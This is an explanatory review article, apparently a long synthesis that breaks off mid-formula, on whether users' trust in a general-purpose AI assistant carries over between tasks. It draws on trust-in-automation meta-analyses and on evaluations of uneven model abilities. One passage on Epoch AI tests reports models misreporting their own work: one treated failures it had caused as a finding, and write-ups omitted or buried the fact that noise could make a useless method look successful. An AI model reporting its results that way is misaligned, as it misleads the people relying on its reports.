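# Does trust in a general-purpose AI assistant carry over from one task to another?

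## What does it mean for trust to carry over between tasks?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a single system that handles many unrelated kinds of request, such as fixing a sentence, debugging a script, explaining a rash and planning a holiday. It is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. The assistant is better at some tasks than others, sometimes much better, so how far to trust it depends on the task. Carry-over means that experience with the assistant on one task affects how much people trust or use it on a different task.

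*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) starts with a student who has an AI system fix the grammar in an essay, then without hesitation trusts the same system's itinerary for an unfamiliar city. The student can check the grammar, at least roughly, by rereading, but can't check the itinerary that way and may only learn during the trip that a museum is closed. The student is treating good grammar as evidence of good travel advice, and whether that is a mistake depends on several things that are easy to confuse.

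### Trust, reliance and delegation

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers, navigation aids and similar machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: the user expects an agent to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's output or handing it the task. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or are more confident in their own manual control. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

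Whether trust carries over can therefore depend on whether it is measured as an attitude or as behaviour. A good grammar session might raise the student's opinion of the assistant's travel advice without changing which itinerary they follow.

Delegation is a form of reliance in which the user hands over a task, often before seeing any output. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) studied teams of people and AI agents in a question-answering game, and distinguished letting the AI act without knowing what it will answer from judging a suggestion the user can already see. Biswas and colleagues instead count accepting a finished answer unrevised as delegation, and contrast it with consultation, where the user asks for ideas and keeps the decision. The narrower sense, delegating before seeing the answer, matters here because the user has only past experience to go on, much of it from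 other tasks. A user who reads a travel itinerary before accepting it can notice that it puts two distant districts in one morning. Carry-over should therefore affect delegation more than adoption, though this is a conjecture. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent that can take actions, observes that when the system sends an email or changes a file, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all.

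### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They define resolution as how sharply trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is poor, large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust.

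Specificity describes which parts of a system a person's trust applies to. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to what it can do, which was later called component-specific trust. A person with low functional specificity has one level of trust that reflects the whole system, later called system-wide trust. (Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, meaning how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment.)

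A user's trust can be specific and still have poor resolution. Suppose a user thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time on grammar and 65% on travel, when the true figures are 95% and 40%. The user distinguishes between the tasks, but underestimates the difference in accuracy so much that the distinction is of little help.

Calibration is the most easily misunderstood of these terms, because it can hold on average and fail in every individual case. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with language models' confidence scores. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is, statistically, perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues call the missing property discrimination, and note that research on how people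 judge their own knowledge has a similar concept called resolution. A user's trust in an assistant can likewise match its average accuracy without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a change in competence is hard to notice

To trust an assistant differently on each task, a user needs some sign that it has moved from a task it does reliably to one it does less reliably. Lee and See argue that the level of detail in a display influences whether people trust one mode of a controller, the controller as a whole, or a group of controllers. A plant's control room can give each controller its own readout, but a typical chat window shows one name and one stream of text, whatever the request. Biswas and colleagues suggest that this uniform interface reinforces the habit of forming one expectation for every task.

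In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the breadth of language models can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that masks their weak spots. The style of the answers adds to the problem, because models present invented content in the same fluent, often confident language as accurate content, and readers take that fluency as a sign of reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. A fabricated citation has the same form as a real one, so its appearance would not have prompted the lawyers to check it.

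Experiments support the part of that argument about style. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own numerical confidence. Given the default explanations, people tended to overestimate accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve correctness. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results support the idea that readers take cues from wording and that default wording is a poor guide to accuracy. However, the experiments were not designed to follow users from one kind of request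 to another, and the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are long superseded.

This also happens outside chatbots. Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on features such as response speed, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. An explicit confidence score doesn't always help the user either. In the game that Gor and colleagues studied, the models' reported confidence was close to chance when human and AI disagreed, which is when a player most needs it.

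### A worked example

In an invented example, an assistant is right on 95% of requests of kind A and 40% of kind B, while the user working alone is right on 60% of each. The two kinds are equally common, and a mistake is equally serious on either.

| What the user does | Right on A | Right on B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the assistant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always relies | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
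| Relies on A only | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Relies on a random half of requests | 77.5% | 50% | 63.75% |
| Relies on B only | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The assistant's average accuracy is (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5%. A user who expects that accuracy on every request has trust that is correct on average, and they always rely on the assistant because 67.5% beats their own 60%. They do better overall than they would alone, but they get 20 more answers wrong in every hundred B requests than if they had answered those themselves. Their overall accuracy is ten percentage points lower than if they had relied on the assistant only for A requests.

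Changing this user's general level of trust does not improve their accuracy. Raising it leaves their behaviour the same, while lowering it below 60% makes them stop relying on the assistant, and their accuracy drops to 60%. They can get above 67.5% only by telling A from B.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this comparison. Its baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher, which is 67.5% here. Its benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who uses the available information in each case, which is 77.5% if the only information is the kind of request. The difference of ten percentage points is the most that can be gained by combining the person and the AI.

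They then split a real user's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong places. They separate the two by asking how well a rational decision-maker would do with the same amount of reliance as the user. They measure reliance only in cases where the human and AI recommendations differ, but for someone who delegates before seeing an answer, the share of requests handed over can be used instead. In three rows of the table, users hand over exactly half of all requests, and their results are 77.5%, 63.75% and 50%. A researcher who recorded only how often people used the assistant could not tell these users apart. The 13.75 points that the random user loses are all discrimination loss.

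A user who always relies on the assistant makes no case-by-case choices that could be good or bad, so the whole ten-point shortfall counts as reliance loss, even though the cause is that they trust the assistant equally on two very different tasks. Poor resolution can therefore look like plain over-reliance in the data, and a warning to "trust it less" would be the wrong remedy if it led the user to stop relying on the assistant for A as well.

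Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 empirical studies, report that over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. By that definition, a user who relies on the AI only for A, the best policy in the table, still over-relies in five of every hundred A requests. Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case, and instead ask whether following the AI was the better choice given what the user could know. Their definition seems more useful for studying carry-over, because a user deciding whether to give the AI a new kind of task can only go by how likely it is to be right.

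The user's own ability matters as much as the assistant's. Suppose the user alone would be right on only 35% of B requests. Relying on the assistant only for A requests then gives (95 + 35) / 2 = 65%, while relying on it for everything gives 67.5% and becomes the best policy. Similarly, the student with the itinerary might make a worse plan than a chatbot's mediocre one in a city they know nothing about. Accepting the chatbot's plan could then be sensible, even if its good grammar was a bad reason to accept it.

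### Does trust spread, should it, and does failure spread like success?

So far we have assumed that the user has seen a fair sample of both tasks, but real users often have not. A student who has used the assistant only for A has watched it succeed 95% of the time. If they expect the same success rate on B, their trust will be 55 percentage points too high when they start B. Studies sometimes conflate three separate questions about such a user.

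To test whether trust carries over, a researcher has to vary what happens on one task and measure whether trust changes on another, while holding performance on the second task steady. Finding that people who trust an assistant's grammar also trust its travel plans is not enough, because a general inclination to trust could explain both on its own. Some people are more inclined to trust than others, as Lee and See stress, and the difference shows most when a situation is ambiguous. Biswas and colleagues found that people with a higher general propensity to trust automation started tasks with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy, before seeing any results on them.

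Some carry-over of trust is reasonable when an assistant's performance on one task is evidence of how well it will do on another. The same model writes the grammar corrections and the itinerary, and an assistant that garbles simple sentences is probably less reliable at other work too. How much trust should carry over depends on how closely competence on the two tasks is related, and the effect should fade as the user sees results on the new task. Some of the literature instead assumes that users should judge each task separately. Biswas and colleagues take full resetting as the rational benchmark, so what a person believed at the end of one task should not affect where they start in the next. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of people writing with AI in more than one language, applies a related standard called choice independence, under which users should evaluate the assistant separately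 in each language and adjust their use accordingly. Participants would gain nothing by carrying beliefs across if they knew that researchers had scripted the AI's accuracy separately for every task, but ordinary users have no such knowledge. A finding that people fail to reset therefore does not by itself show that they are making an error.

The remaining question is whether trust spreads equally after success and after failure. Lee and See report that negative interactions weigh more than positive ones, and that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust in it. Those findings concern trust in a system that has itself misbehaved, and they leave open whether failure on one task also lowers trust on tasks the system does well. In the worked example, a user who trusts the assistant on B because it succeeded on A loses 20 points of accuracy on each B request. A user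 who distrusts it on A because it failed on B, and so does A alone, loses 35 points on each A request.

Misplaced distrust is also harder to discover than misplaced trust. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, and so learn little that could restore their trust. A user who wrongly relies on B will eventually see its errors, provided that somebody or something reveals them, but a user who has stopped using A may never see the 95%. People can partly avoid this loop by asking for the assistant's answer and comparing it with their own, without following either blindly, but that takes the kind of effort people often turn to an assistant to avoid.

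## What did the meta-analyses of trust in automation measure?

Most of the evidence on what makes people trust machines is older than today's chatbots. It comes from experiments and surveys about robots, decision aids and other automated systems, and several research teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. A meta-analyst converts each study's result into an effect size, a number on a common scale, then averages the effect sizes, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the effect is 0.4 in a study of 50 people and 0.8 in a study of 150, the average weighted by number of people is (50 × 0.4 + 150 × 0.8) / 200 = 0.7.

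Trust researchers mostly report effect sizes on two scales. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely trust rises and falls with something else, such as how well people think the machine performs. Cohen's d, which suits experiments that compare groups, is the difference between two groups' average trust divided by the standard deviation of trust. (Hedges' g is almost the same but corrects for small samples.) By convention, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.5 is medium, and an r of 0.40 or a d of 0.8 is large. Meta-analysts also look for moderators, which are study features that make an effect larger or smaller, but they can test only the features they have recorded for each study.

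### Robots, automation and AI

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 empirical works on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. Ten of these supplied 69 correlations, and eleven supplied 47 experimental effects. The team excluded studies of decision aids, reasoning that robots differ from other automation in that they can move around, for example. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) covered automation in general, with 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. Both teams sorted the possible influences on trust into those related to the machine, the person and the environment, which included the task.

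| Influences on trust | Robots, r | Robots, d | Automation, r | Automation, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few studies | too few studies |

The robot columns come from Hancock and colleagues and the automation columns from Schaefer and colleagues. In both, the machine's characteristics matter most for trust. The person's characteristics seem to matter far more in the later experiments, but the robot figure of −0.02 comes from only two studies, and Hancock and colleagues warned against taking it as proof that people's characteristics are unimportant.

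Hancock and colleagues also divided the robot's influence on trust into its performance and its other attributes. Performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust and an experimental effect of 0.71. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average person who saw the better-performing robot reported more trust than about 76% of those who saw the worse one. The other attributes, such as the robot's personality and how human it looked, had a correlation of only 0.03 but an experimental effect of 0.47.

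The performance figures are less certain than they look. The experimental effect comes from only two studies, and the correlation from five. Chance differences between samples explain only about 3% of the variation among those five, so performance probably mattered much more in some studies than in others, and five studies are too few to find out why. The published confidence interval for the correlation is 0.25 to 0.43, but a rough recalculation that allows for the reported variation between studies gives an interval from about −0.2 to 0.9.

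*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a larger successor by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), kept the same three categories and found further significant influences within them. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) pooled 65 articles on AI and compared chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body. Every category they examined predicted trust, and so did many individual factors, including the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a person. In *Trust in AI*, Hancock (2021) presented these results at a workshop and stressed that reliability "remains critical", but called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and context one of its most neglected topics.

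### One person, one machine, one job

In most of the studies behind these averages, one person used or watched one machine in one setting. Participants almost always rated their trust once, after a specific interaction. The works that Hancock and colleagues pooled include a study of a persuasive robot that helped older adults manage their health and another of people trying to detect deception with automated help. The entry rules of *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2014), a systematic review of 127 studies, show the same pattern. An experiment qualified only if people interacted with "an automated system in order to achieve a goal".

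In a study like this, a machine's reliability is a single number. If a target detector is right 90% of the time, "the detector is reliable" and "the detector is reliable at finding targets" mean the same thing, because finding targets is all it does. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. For those soldiers, trusting the robot meant trusting it with bombs. A general-purpose assistant does many tasks, so when a user calls it reliable, we can't tell which tasks they mean.

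Two of the pooled robot studies name the task in their titles as one of the things they examined. Comparing tasks can show that people trust a robot more for one job than for another, but not whether watching it succeed at the first job changes their trust in it for the second. Hancock and colleagues could not estimate even the simpler effect of task on trust, because they had too few studies to separate task from teamwork. They named task type, task complexity and multitasking as gaps in the research.

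### The effects that nobody pooled

Suppose an assistant does two tasks, correcting grammar and planning travel. Its reliability on each task could affect users' trust in it on both, so there are four possible effects. Two are own-task effects, such as the effect of its grammar reliability on trust in its grammar corrections. The other two are cross-task effects, or carry-over, such as the effect of its grammar reliability on trust in its travel plans. With ten tasks, there are ten possible own-task effects and ninety cross-task effects.

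Experiments with a single-function aid can estimate only how performance on a task affects trust in the aid for that same task, and averaging more of them does not change this. Suppose that in two populations of users, better grammar raises trust in an assistant's grammar by a d of 0.7. Trust in its travel plans also rises by 0.7 in the first population, where trust is system-wide, but does not change in the second, where trust is component-specific. A researcher who tests both populations with a grammar checker that does nothing else will get 0.7 each time. The pooled figure for robot performance, 0.71, is therefore consistent with either complete carry-over or none.

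It seems reasonable to use the own-task effect as a rough ceiling on carryover, assuming that people usually infer more about grammar than about travel from the assistant's grammar record. These averages cannot be used to test that assumption.

The meta-analyses also have no moderator for how different two tasks are. Trust probably carries over more strongly from grammar to style advice than from grammar to medical questions. To check this, a meta-analyst would need many cross-task effects, each with a measure of how different its two tasks are, to see whether the effect shrinks as the difference grows. Experiments that gave people several aids at once and made one of them fail come closer to supplying such effects, but they belong to a separate and much smaller body of research.

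The timing of the measurements is a further limit. A researcher needs at least two measurements to see trust move from one task to another, such as trust in the travel plans before and after the grammar session. A single rating at the end of an interaction cannot show whether trust moved, and if the machine had done several things, the rating would have combined trust in each of them in unknown proportions.

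### Newer meta-analyses that include chatbots

Studies of general-purpose assistants could have changed this, because they have more than one task to choose from. The most detailed of the newer meta-analyses is *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 106 effects from 65 articles on chatbots, voice assistants and generative AI, published between 2015 and mid-2024, with 44,803 participants in total. Trust had a correlation of 0.43 with perceived performance, similar to its correlations with perceived usefulness (0.42), social influence (0.45) and the feeling of being with a social being (0.44).

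For each study, Zhang and colleagues recorded the influences and outcomes, the sample, the users' culture, their experience with AI assistants and the setting in which they used one, but not how many tasks the assistant performed. They found that performance mattered twice as much for practical uses such as healthcare and finance (0.58) as for uses they classed as pleasure-oriented, such as shopping and home assistants (0.29). This finding does concern tasks, but it comes from comparing different studies with different participants, so the team did not follow anyone from one use to another. To make the comparison, they first removed every study that covered more than one type of setting. This is a normal way to keep the groups separate, but it discards the studies most likely to contain information about carry-over.

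Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled still more data, with 592 effects from 120 studies. Yu's search ended in April 2023, and the analysis excludes generative AI. Yu adopts the formula "A trusts B with respect to issue X", in which X is the activity at stake, and treats features of the task as one group of influences on trust. But the moderators Yu tested were how researchers measured trust, the AI's physical or virtual form, the study's design and its setting. Testing carry-over requires comparing the same person's trust in the same AI on two tasks, and none of these moderators captures that. Yu's survey of methods also lists trust in a subsequent task among the behaviours that researchers have used to measure trust in AI, but using it that way assumes that trust carries over, which is the question here.

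Other recent work mostly looks at culture or at willingness to use AI. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on AI chatbots up to December 2024, tested cultural moderators and found that perceived usefulness has a stronger effect on trust in Western cultures. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, with correlations of 0.69 in Eastern and 0.23 in Western samples. Because these two meta-analyses cover overlapping literature and disagree about the direction of the moderator, neither result deserves much confidence. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* covers only one general-purpose assistant, but its outcome is adoption, and its moderators are cultural and demographic. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 effects from 76,142 people, found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21) and argues that the aversion depends strongly on context. This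 also describes how attitudes differ between contexts, which would be true whether or not trust carries over between tasks.

Part of the shortage comes from the primary research, since meta-analyses can only pool what earlier studies measured. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) notes that few empirical studies map how trust varies by task. Even fewer studies vary success on one task and measure trust on another.

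### What still holds for general-purpose assistants

Perceived performance is linked to trust in the robot studies, in the pool that covers four kinds of AI, and in the work on assistants, so the link does not depend on the machine having one function. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, found across 40 studies that expecting an AI to be useful and to perform well influenced people's acceptance of it indirectly, through trust and attitudes. A reasonable starting assumption is that people who see an assistant do a task well will trust it more on that task and be more willing to use it.

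It is harder to say how much more. A correlation of 0.43 means that perceived performance and trust share about 18% of their variation, and part of that may come from the method. When the same person rates both on one questionnaire, a general liking for the assistant will raise both ratings. Hancock and colleagues also caution that people's reported trust in a robot does not always match what they do.

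The distinction between perceived and actual performance matters more for an assistant than it did for an alarm. If trust follows perceived performance, a user who can't judge the assistant's performance on a new task, as with the student's itinerary, may estimate it from the assistant's record on other tasks. The older findings suggest this conjecture but do not test it. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* comes close to it by advising researchers to improve robots' performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. But this advice has little support, because the model that compared such situations with one another gave no significant result.

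Attributes other than performance probably affect trust in chatbots too, which complicates any test of carry-over. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that some factors that influence trust have no bearing on how well the AI performs. A chatbot's name, tone and politeness are the same for every request, so a friendly manner could raise trust in both its grammar and its medical answers, even if users learned nothing about one from the other. An experimenter has to keep that manner fixed to isolate carry-over.

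## How uneven are the abilities of today's assistants?

Carrying trust over from one task to another would do little harm if assistants were about equally good at everything, because one level of trust would suit every task. The invented assistant in the worked example was right on 95% of one kind of request and 40% of another. Real assistants still have gaps that large, though not in the same places as in 2023, when researchers gave this unevenness its usual name.

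### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

The name comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues had some consultants develop a new product and plan its launch, in 18 subtasks that suited GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality, a large effect (d of about 0.96). Other consultants had to combine information from a spreadsheet and interviews to solve a business case, which the researchers had designed so that the AI would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of them reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and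 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

In the published article, Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the jagged frontier by how AI help affects people's work, improving performance on some tasks and worsening it on others, even when the tasks belong to one workflow and seem similarly difficult. This frontier depends on how much the user relies on the AI as well as on the model's ability, since a wrong answer does little damage if the user rejects it. Most people now use the phrase more loosely, for differences in what the AI itself can do.

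The experiment showed that such gaps existed, but not how common they were, because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. It also didn't test whether trust carries over, because different consultants did the two tasks. GPT-4 has long been superseded, so the findings about its particular strengths and weaknesses are out of date.

### One model, different tasks

A current assistant's success rate can vary widely between tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks in simulation. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried it in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor.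 But neither it nor any other model got any laundry into a washing machine.

Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but chance doesn't explain a gap this wide. With 95% confidence, a system that succeeds in all ten attempts has a true success rate above 74%, and one that fails all ten has a rate below 26%.

Few people ask a chatbot to steer a humanoid robot, so tests on office work are closer to ordinary use. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own daily work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. The top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic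 in Epoch's style from many examples, it produced one cluttered with too much information. To a user, the two requests may sound almost the same.

GPT-6 Astra made a less visible mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated those failures as a key finding about the models. The newest models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of them met the employee standard. (Dropping a task once models can do it makes the remaining test harder, so the scores slightly understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.)

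OpenAI measured a similar contrast in its own agents in a November 2026 report subtitled "The jagged frontier". The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after its training (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If the two figures are comparable, the gap in success rates is 54 percentage points, almost exactly the gap in the worked example.

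Broad labels such as "coding" can hide these differences. Hong and colleagues list coding among the clearly defined tasks that models do relatively well. Yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but calls it "bad at" software engineering. Both can be right, since writing a short data-analysis script and changing a large software system require different abilities. A user who has learned that an assistant "is good at code" may therefore still not know which coding tasks to trust it with.

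### Tasks that a program can check

The best-supported pattern in these gaps is that models do better when success is easy to verify. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

The likely reason is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, is scored on each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, as it can for many problems in mathematics and code. It's much harder to write a program that scores whether a research question is interesting. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress since 2024 but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

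METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify, but do much worse when a challenge calls for strategic judgment. In November METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

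Weak performance on open-ended work can also be hard to notice. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new method for training language models. It then compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Sol's write-up left this out and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing, so a reader who trusted either one would have mistaken a failure for a success.

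Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 experiment, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps are subtler than simple errors or invented facts. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors but called the first version "accurate and joyless". Fable also explained the rhythm and word choice of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes but had not noticed any of them. This is one expert's impression of one project, and Mollick was sometimes unsure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

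If this pattern holds for everyday requests, it makes carry-over riskier. Users mostly see an assistant succeed on tasks where they can check the result, such as a formula that gives the right total. If assistants are also best at those tasks, these successes are a biased sample, and trust based on them will tend to be too high for requests that call for judgment. This is a conjecture, because users can't always check what a program can. For example, many people could not follow a mathematical proof that a program can verify.

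The pattern also has exceptions. Anyone can see whether the laundry is in the machine, and a program can test much of the software that OpenAI's agents failed to write. Verifiability makes it easier to train a skill, but doesn't guarantee that a developer has trained it well. (Whether the tasks that defeat AI are also the ones that people find hard is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

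### Are better models better at everything?

Models also seem to have a general ability that raises performance on many tasks at once, so success at one task may be better evidence about another than the contrasts so far suggest. Epoch AI relies on something like this ability when it combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, for example. A single score would make little sense if models that did well on one benchmark did no better than average on the rest.

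The late-2026 rankings are consistent with this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index and took the first two places in Artificial Analysis's robot test. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads the GDPx benchmark. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports that language models now hold the top two places in the company's ranking, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. This evidence is informal, since agreement about the top places is much weaker evidence than a correlation across many models and tasks. Still, it would be surprising if skills in such different fields had nothing in common.

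A common factor does not make any single model equally good at everything, however. Suppose four invented models have the following accuracy.

| Model | Grammar | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 65% | 10% |
| Second | 75% | 20% |
| Third | 85% | 30% |
| Newest | 95% | 40% |

Across the four models, the correlation between grammar and travel scores is a perfect 1, because every model that is better at grammar is better at travel by the same amount. Yet each model scores 55 percentage points lower on travel than on grammar. A correlation across models measures how they rank against one another and is not affected by one task being harder for all of them. Someone who uses only the newest model never sees the other models' scores, and can't tell from its 95% on grammar that it scores 40% on travel.

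The strength of the correlation also depends on which models the researcher includes. Suppose a model's score on a test is the sum of how easy the test is, the model's general ability, and its particular strength or weakness on that test. The test's easiness is the same for every model, so it does not affect the correlation. If the particular strengths are unrelated from test to test, two tests have only general ability in common, and the correlation between them is V / (V + E), where V is the variance of general ability across the included models and E is the variance of the particular strengths.

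For a mix of old and new models, V might be 100 and E 10, giving a correlation of 100 / 110, or about 0.91. General ability varies much less among the few best current models. If V falls to 5 while E stays at 10, the correlation drops to 5 / 15, or about 0.33. A high correlation over several years of releases may therefore mostly reflect that newer models are better at nearly everything, and may be of little help in predicting how two current rivals differ on a given task.

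The common factor is more useful for choosing between assistants than for deciding which tasks to give one. If one assistant is clearly better than another at grammar, it's probably a stronger model and so likely to plan better trips too. But it may still plan worse trips than the user would, just as GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the robot test but could not load a washing machine.

### What users have learned can expire

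A user could in principle learn an assistant's strengths and weaknesses by using it for long enough, but each new release changes them, improving performance on some tasks much more than on others.

The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 physical tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Earlier models had failed at one of the tasks, unfolding a T-shirt, in all 143 valid attempts, but GPT-6.2 Astra did it. Someone who had watched those failures would have had good reason to think that AI could not unfold a T-shirt, but would have been wrong once the next model arrived.

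Such a belief can also become outdated after a long period without progress. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable improvement from August 2025 to August 2026, then a steep rise over the next three months. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% during that year, then to 43% over the next three months.

In the worked example, the best policy was to rely on the assistant only for A, because the user alone was 60% accurate on B and the assistant was 40% accurate. Suppose a new release raises the assistant's accuracy on B to 75% and leaves A unchanged. Relying on the assistant for both tasks now gives an average accuracy of (95 + 75) / 2 = 85%, while the old policy still gives 77.5%. A user who keeps to the old policy is 15 percentage points less accurate on B than they could be and, if they no longer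 look at the assistant's answers to B, may never find out.

Users can't correct for this unevenness by trusting each new model more on every task. GPT-6.2 Astra was more than twice as successful as its predecessor on XDOF's tasks, but its results on laundry would have disappointed anyone who took that as a sign that it could now do housework.

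## How far should trust in one task carry over to another?

An assistant does some tasks better than others, but one that is better than its peers at one task tends to be better at many. A user who sees an assistant do well on task A therefore has some reason to expect more of it on task B. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much more.

### The correlation benchmark

Suppose a user is unsure how accurate an assistant is on A and on B. For each task they have a best guess (the mean) and a spread (the standard deviation), which measures how far off that guess is likely to be. They also have a view of how closely the two accuracies go together, which we can write as a correlation r. If their beliefs are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then after learning the assistant's accuracy on A they should expect its accuracy on B to be

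mean(B) + r × (spread of B / spread of A) × (A − mean(A)).

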